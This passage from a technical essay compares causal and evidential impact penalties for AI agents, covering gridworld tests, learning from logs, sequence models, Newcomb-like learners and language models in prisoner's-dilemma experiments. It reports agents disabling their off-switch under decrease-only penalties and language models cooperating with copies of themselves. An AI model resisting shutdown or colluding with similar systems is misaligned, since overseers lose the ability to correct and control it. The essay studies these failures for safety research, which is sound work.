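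Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five small grid puzzles. The agent had to avoid getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with simulated idling | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
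| Same, without simulated idling | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same as first row, but penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same as first row, but with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same as first row, but with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
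| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

One-sided penalties worked better at the dam, but they do worse in the off-switch column. An agent that disables its off-switch increases its own ability to achieve things, so a penalty on decreases alone doesn't deter it. Using the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered any change.

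They also tested a cruder measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It failed a box-pushing puzzle under every baseline, because moving the box in any direction was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to the best possible score, because they gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into a corner, which rules out many more states than pushing it aside.

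In these puzzles, conditioning on the agent's action would have given the same penalties as intervening on it, so they could not have distinguished an evidential penalty from a causal one. The two differ only if the agent's choice is evidence about something the penalty's model leaves out, such as the weather or someone's forecast. Here the agent chooses its moves from the visible grid, the model has the same information, and nobody predicts the moves. The closest thing to a hidden cause is the clock in Turner and colleagues' puzzles, which determines when the shutdown happens and which the agent can't see. But because the agent's policy responds only to the visible grid, its choice in a given position gives no further information about the time.

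A suitable test would need only a small change. For example, a puzzle could add the wind from the shopping robot's house and make that wind visible to the policy but not to the penalty's model.

### Recent uses

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation that penalises only decreases. Its grid is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly, and vats stand in its way. In the basic grid, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it.

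When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without a penalty rescued them 98.7% of the time, because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. The penalty alone reduced this to 0.3%. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8%. The agent sees the whole grid, including the person, so these results also can't distinguish the causal version from the evidential one.

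Tong and colleagues' learning rule keeps the highest value observed for each action instead of averaging outcomes. This gives the right answer in a grid without chance events, but would give an odd one if there were a hidden cause. At the dam, the best day with the spillway shut has no damage and the best day with it open has damage of 5, so the penalty for opening it would be 5, compared with a causal figure of −1.5 and an evidential one of +21.3.

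Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the whole state. The penalty compares what the agent expects before it acts with what it expects after acting and seeing a human's reply. For auxiliary functions uᵢ, it is the average of

|E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where b is the earlier belief and b′ the later one. If b′ treats the reply as evidence, the agent loses points for learning something. Suppose the only auxiliary function is whether a backup generator works, and the agent is 90% sure that it does. The human switches the agent off 80% of the time if the generator is broken and 10% of the time if it works. After being switched off, the agent should be only 53% sure that the generator works, so the penalty is 0.37, although the agent did nothing to the generator. Good news counts as well, since a reply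 to carry on raises the probability to 98%.

This differs from the evidential penalty in earlier sections because the news comes from the human's reply, not the agent's choice. In Nayebi's design, deferring to the human takes priority over the impact penalty, so the agent would still wait for a reply. But the penalty alone could give an agent a reason to avoid finding things out.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, but also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

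The same experiments included two kinds of automatic error report. One listed every file edited in the last round if anything had gone wrong, while the other used counterfactuals to identify the code that broke the tests. The first resembles an evidential penalty, because it can flag a harmless edit that only coincided with an error. The results suggest that feedback about downstream effects can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

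*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes an insurance-style charge for each action, equal to the risk of loss under do(a) minus the risk under do(a⁰), where a⁰ is the default written into the contract, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. Negative charges become zero, so the penalty is one-sided. The operator can estimate the two risks with a simulator, a causal model, or logged records of past behaviour. Estimates from logged records are not guaranteed to be causal, even though the formula uses "do".

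### Learning a penalty from logs

Suppose the dam's designer has years of records showing whether the spillway was open each day and how much damage occurred, but not the weather the controller saw. A penalty learned from the averages in these records is the evidential one, +21.3. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q-values, has the same problem because it moves its estimate for each state and action towards the outcomes that followed them, and so settles on an average over the occasions when the agent chose that action. More records make the estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to the causal figure.

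Training a simulator on the records and then intervening in it doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that any model with several hidden states has an equivalent with a single hidden state that gives the same probabilities for all actions and observations, so no amount of logged data could distinguish the two. But in the second model, intervening gives the same answer as conditioning, because only one hidden state is possible and an action reveals nothing about it. A simulator trained on the dam's records without the weather could therefore predict damage of 22.5 for do(open), the average on days when the controller opened the spillway.

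Random actions help only if the designer can tell which ones were random. Suppose the controller tosses a coin on half the days and follows its usual habits on the rest. The difference across all days is +7.7, which still has the wrong sign. Using only the coin-toss days gives −1.5, which has the correct sign.

The designer could instead record how likely the controller was to take the action it took. At the dam, it opens the spillway with probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise. Dividing each day's damage by the probability of that day's action, and then averaging over all days, gives

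Open: 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 / 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 / 0.1 = 8.5

Shut: 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 / 0.1 + 0 = 10

The difference is the causal −1.5, although no one recorded the weather. The method works because it gives more weight to rare choices, such as leaving the spillway shut in a storm. It fails if the controller never makes those choices. The method is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which often reasons in writing before it acts. By the end of the reasoning, the action may be almost certain. The developer would therefore need to estimate the action's probability from before the reasoning began, for example by running the agent many times on the same input.

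### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as language models do with text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why such a model can draw false conclusions when it starts to act. In the training data, the actions may come from people who knew things the model can't observe, so each action is evidence about those things. When the model later generates an action itself, it treats that action as the same kind of evidence.

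Suppose someone trains a sequence model on the fault-reporting agent's records without the sensor readings. The model learns that reports occur on 6.4% of shifts and that a fault follows 70% of them. If it then runs without sensors and generates reports at the same rate, it will predict a 70% chance of a fault after each report. The actual chance on those shifts is still 5%, so the model might order spare parts for a healthy machine. Ortega and colleagues call such errors auto-suggestive delusions.

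Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own actions as interventions. The model still takes account of what an action causes, but infers nothing from the action about the hidden state. They show that training can produce either behaviour. A model trained to predict a teacher's recorded actions learns to condition on actions. A model learns to treat its actions as interventions when it takes its own actions during training and the teacher indicates what they would have done at each point.

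The problem also arises when a designer asks a language model to forecast the damage if an agent reports a fault and if it stays silent. People who report faults have usually found one, so a forecast based on patterns in ordinary text would be evidential. A capable model may still give the causal answer, because it can infer that reports don't cause faults. The wording could also matter, because "the agent reported a fault" is evidence about the machine's condition, but "someone made the agent send a report, whatever its sensors indicated" is not. The designer could check the forecasts on cases like this one, where the causal penalty is known to be zero.

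Records of a model's own actions avoid the problem if they include its entire input, because they then contain everything the policy saw. Shortening the input before training the penalty's model makes the records misleading again.

### Penalties over several steps

Most agents take many actions in a row. Let h be the history so far, aₜ the next action and eₜ the observation that follows it. Everitt and colleagues define the value of a plan step by step, as the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of continuing from there. They give three versions, which use different probabilities for the next observation:

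Action-evidential: P(eₜ | h, aₜ)

Policy-evidential: P(eₜ | h, aₜ, all later actions follow the plan)

Causal: P(eₜ | h, do(aₜ))

An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent has a 50% chance of being infected, which would reduce its payoff by 10. Seeing a doctor would cure any infection but reduce the payoff by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time.

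Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, but the action-evidential agent doesn't treat its refusal as evidence until it meets the kitten. It values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it accepts a loss of 4 to go. The policy-evidential agent treats its planned refusal as evidence that it is probably healthy. It therefore values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and stays at home, although this plan would not cure an infection. The causal agent goes to the doctor because it values skipping the visit at −4.4, even with the pleasure of petting a kitten included.

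Everitt and colleagues prove that there is no separate policy-causal version, because setting future actions from outside reveals nothing about the next observation. (The policy-level penalty discussed earlier is different. It sets the decision rule that a forecaster reads, not just a list of future actions.)

The action-evidential and causal versions fit the stepwise baseline, which compares one action with one no-op. The inaction baseline covers a whole episode of doing nothing, so its evidential counterpart is the policy-evidential version. Suppose an episode at the waterworks has eight steps. A power fault has a probability of 0.0001 and stops the agent from acting throughout the episode. A healthy agent idles at one step in ten, and observations give no other sign of a fault. The table shows the probability of a fault that each method would use when predicting damage in the world where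 the agent never acts:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-evidential | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Action-evidential | 0.1% | 50% | 99.99% |
| Causal, as defined above | 0.01% | 9% | 99.9% |
| Simulator with every action set to ∅ | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The causal version goes wrong after the first step because h includes the agent's earlier actions, and all three versions treat those as evidence. This is reasonable for actions the agent has taken, and harmless when comparing the immediate effects of two actions, since both branches share the same history. But in an imagined episode of inaction, each no-op becomes part of h and makes a power fault look more likely. A causal baseline for a whole episode therefore has to set every action by intervention, as the simulators in the gridworld experiments did.

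### Learning agents that face a predictor

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learning agents whose environment responds to their policy as well as their actions in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. These agents estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best once the agent has adopted it. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the agent can't settle on an optimal policy. In others, it may never settle on any policy.

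Newcomb's problem shows why. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses a version with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box, but not the random draw that decides each round. At any given probability, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever choice the agent makes, so taking both boxes earns $1 more on average. A learner that compares these averages moves towards always taking both. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the learner ends up averaging $2 per round, whereas an agent that always took only the opaque box would average $9.

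If the predictor could also foresee the random draw, the averages would be $9 for taking one box and $2 for taking both, and the same learner would take one box. So whether a learner behaves like a causal or an evidential agent can depend on what the predictor has access to as well as on the learning algorithm.

The results of Bell and colleagues concern rewards, but attainable utility preservation can learn its auxiliary Q-values in a similar way. In the evacuation example, suppose the civil defence office reads a fixed policy that sometimes demolishes the building and sometimes does nothing. The office is then equally likely to have evacuated the district whichever action the agent takes, so the learned difference between the two actions is one displaced person, which is the causal figure.

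This changes if the designer pools records from different versions of the agent. Suppose one version acts on 90% of days and the office evacuates on 95% of the days that version runs, while another acts on 10% of days and the office evacuates on 5% of the days that version runs. With equal numbers of records from each, evacuations accompany 86% of the days with a demolition and 14% of the days without one. The learned difference is then 721. The agent's version affects both its actions and the office's forecasts, so leaving it out of the records has the same effect as leaving out the weather at the dam.

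The infra-Bayesian agent in the 2026 experiments avoids settling on taking both boxes by evaluating whole policies and choosing the best one, but the experimenters gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the link between its policy and the prediction, so it had nothing to learn. The experiments show that a program can plan with policy-level predictions once someone supplies that link. An agent learning a policy-level penalty would have to discover the link itself, for example by trying different policies and observing how others respond. The paper also includes experiments in which the agent learns, but those use slot machines with hidden traps and no predictor.

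### Language models

Tests have so far examined language models' choices and stated views, not the penalties they would compute. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes questions with uncontroversial answers, which test ability, and questions on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

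A model's answer to Newcomb's problem doesn't show which forecast it would compute for an impact penalty. A model that picks one box may still be able to distinguish conditioning from intervening, and could compute either forecast on request.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models behave towards others like them. In their main experiment, the models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level.

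Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten decisions, and never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

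The models' written reasoning suggests they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. They seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which is how an evidential agent would use it. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect.

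These differences could matter if a designer asked a language model to forecast an agent's impact. For the 1,000 perfect copies discussed earlier, a model that links the copies' choices would forecast the evidential difference of 1,000, and a model that treats them as separate would forecast the causal difference of 1. The experiment doesn't establish that either model would make these forecasts, because it tested a decision rather than two forecasts and supplied the similarity score in advance.

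The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An evidential penalty based on forecasts like these could penalise an agent for damage done by systems whose choices are unrelated to its own.
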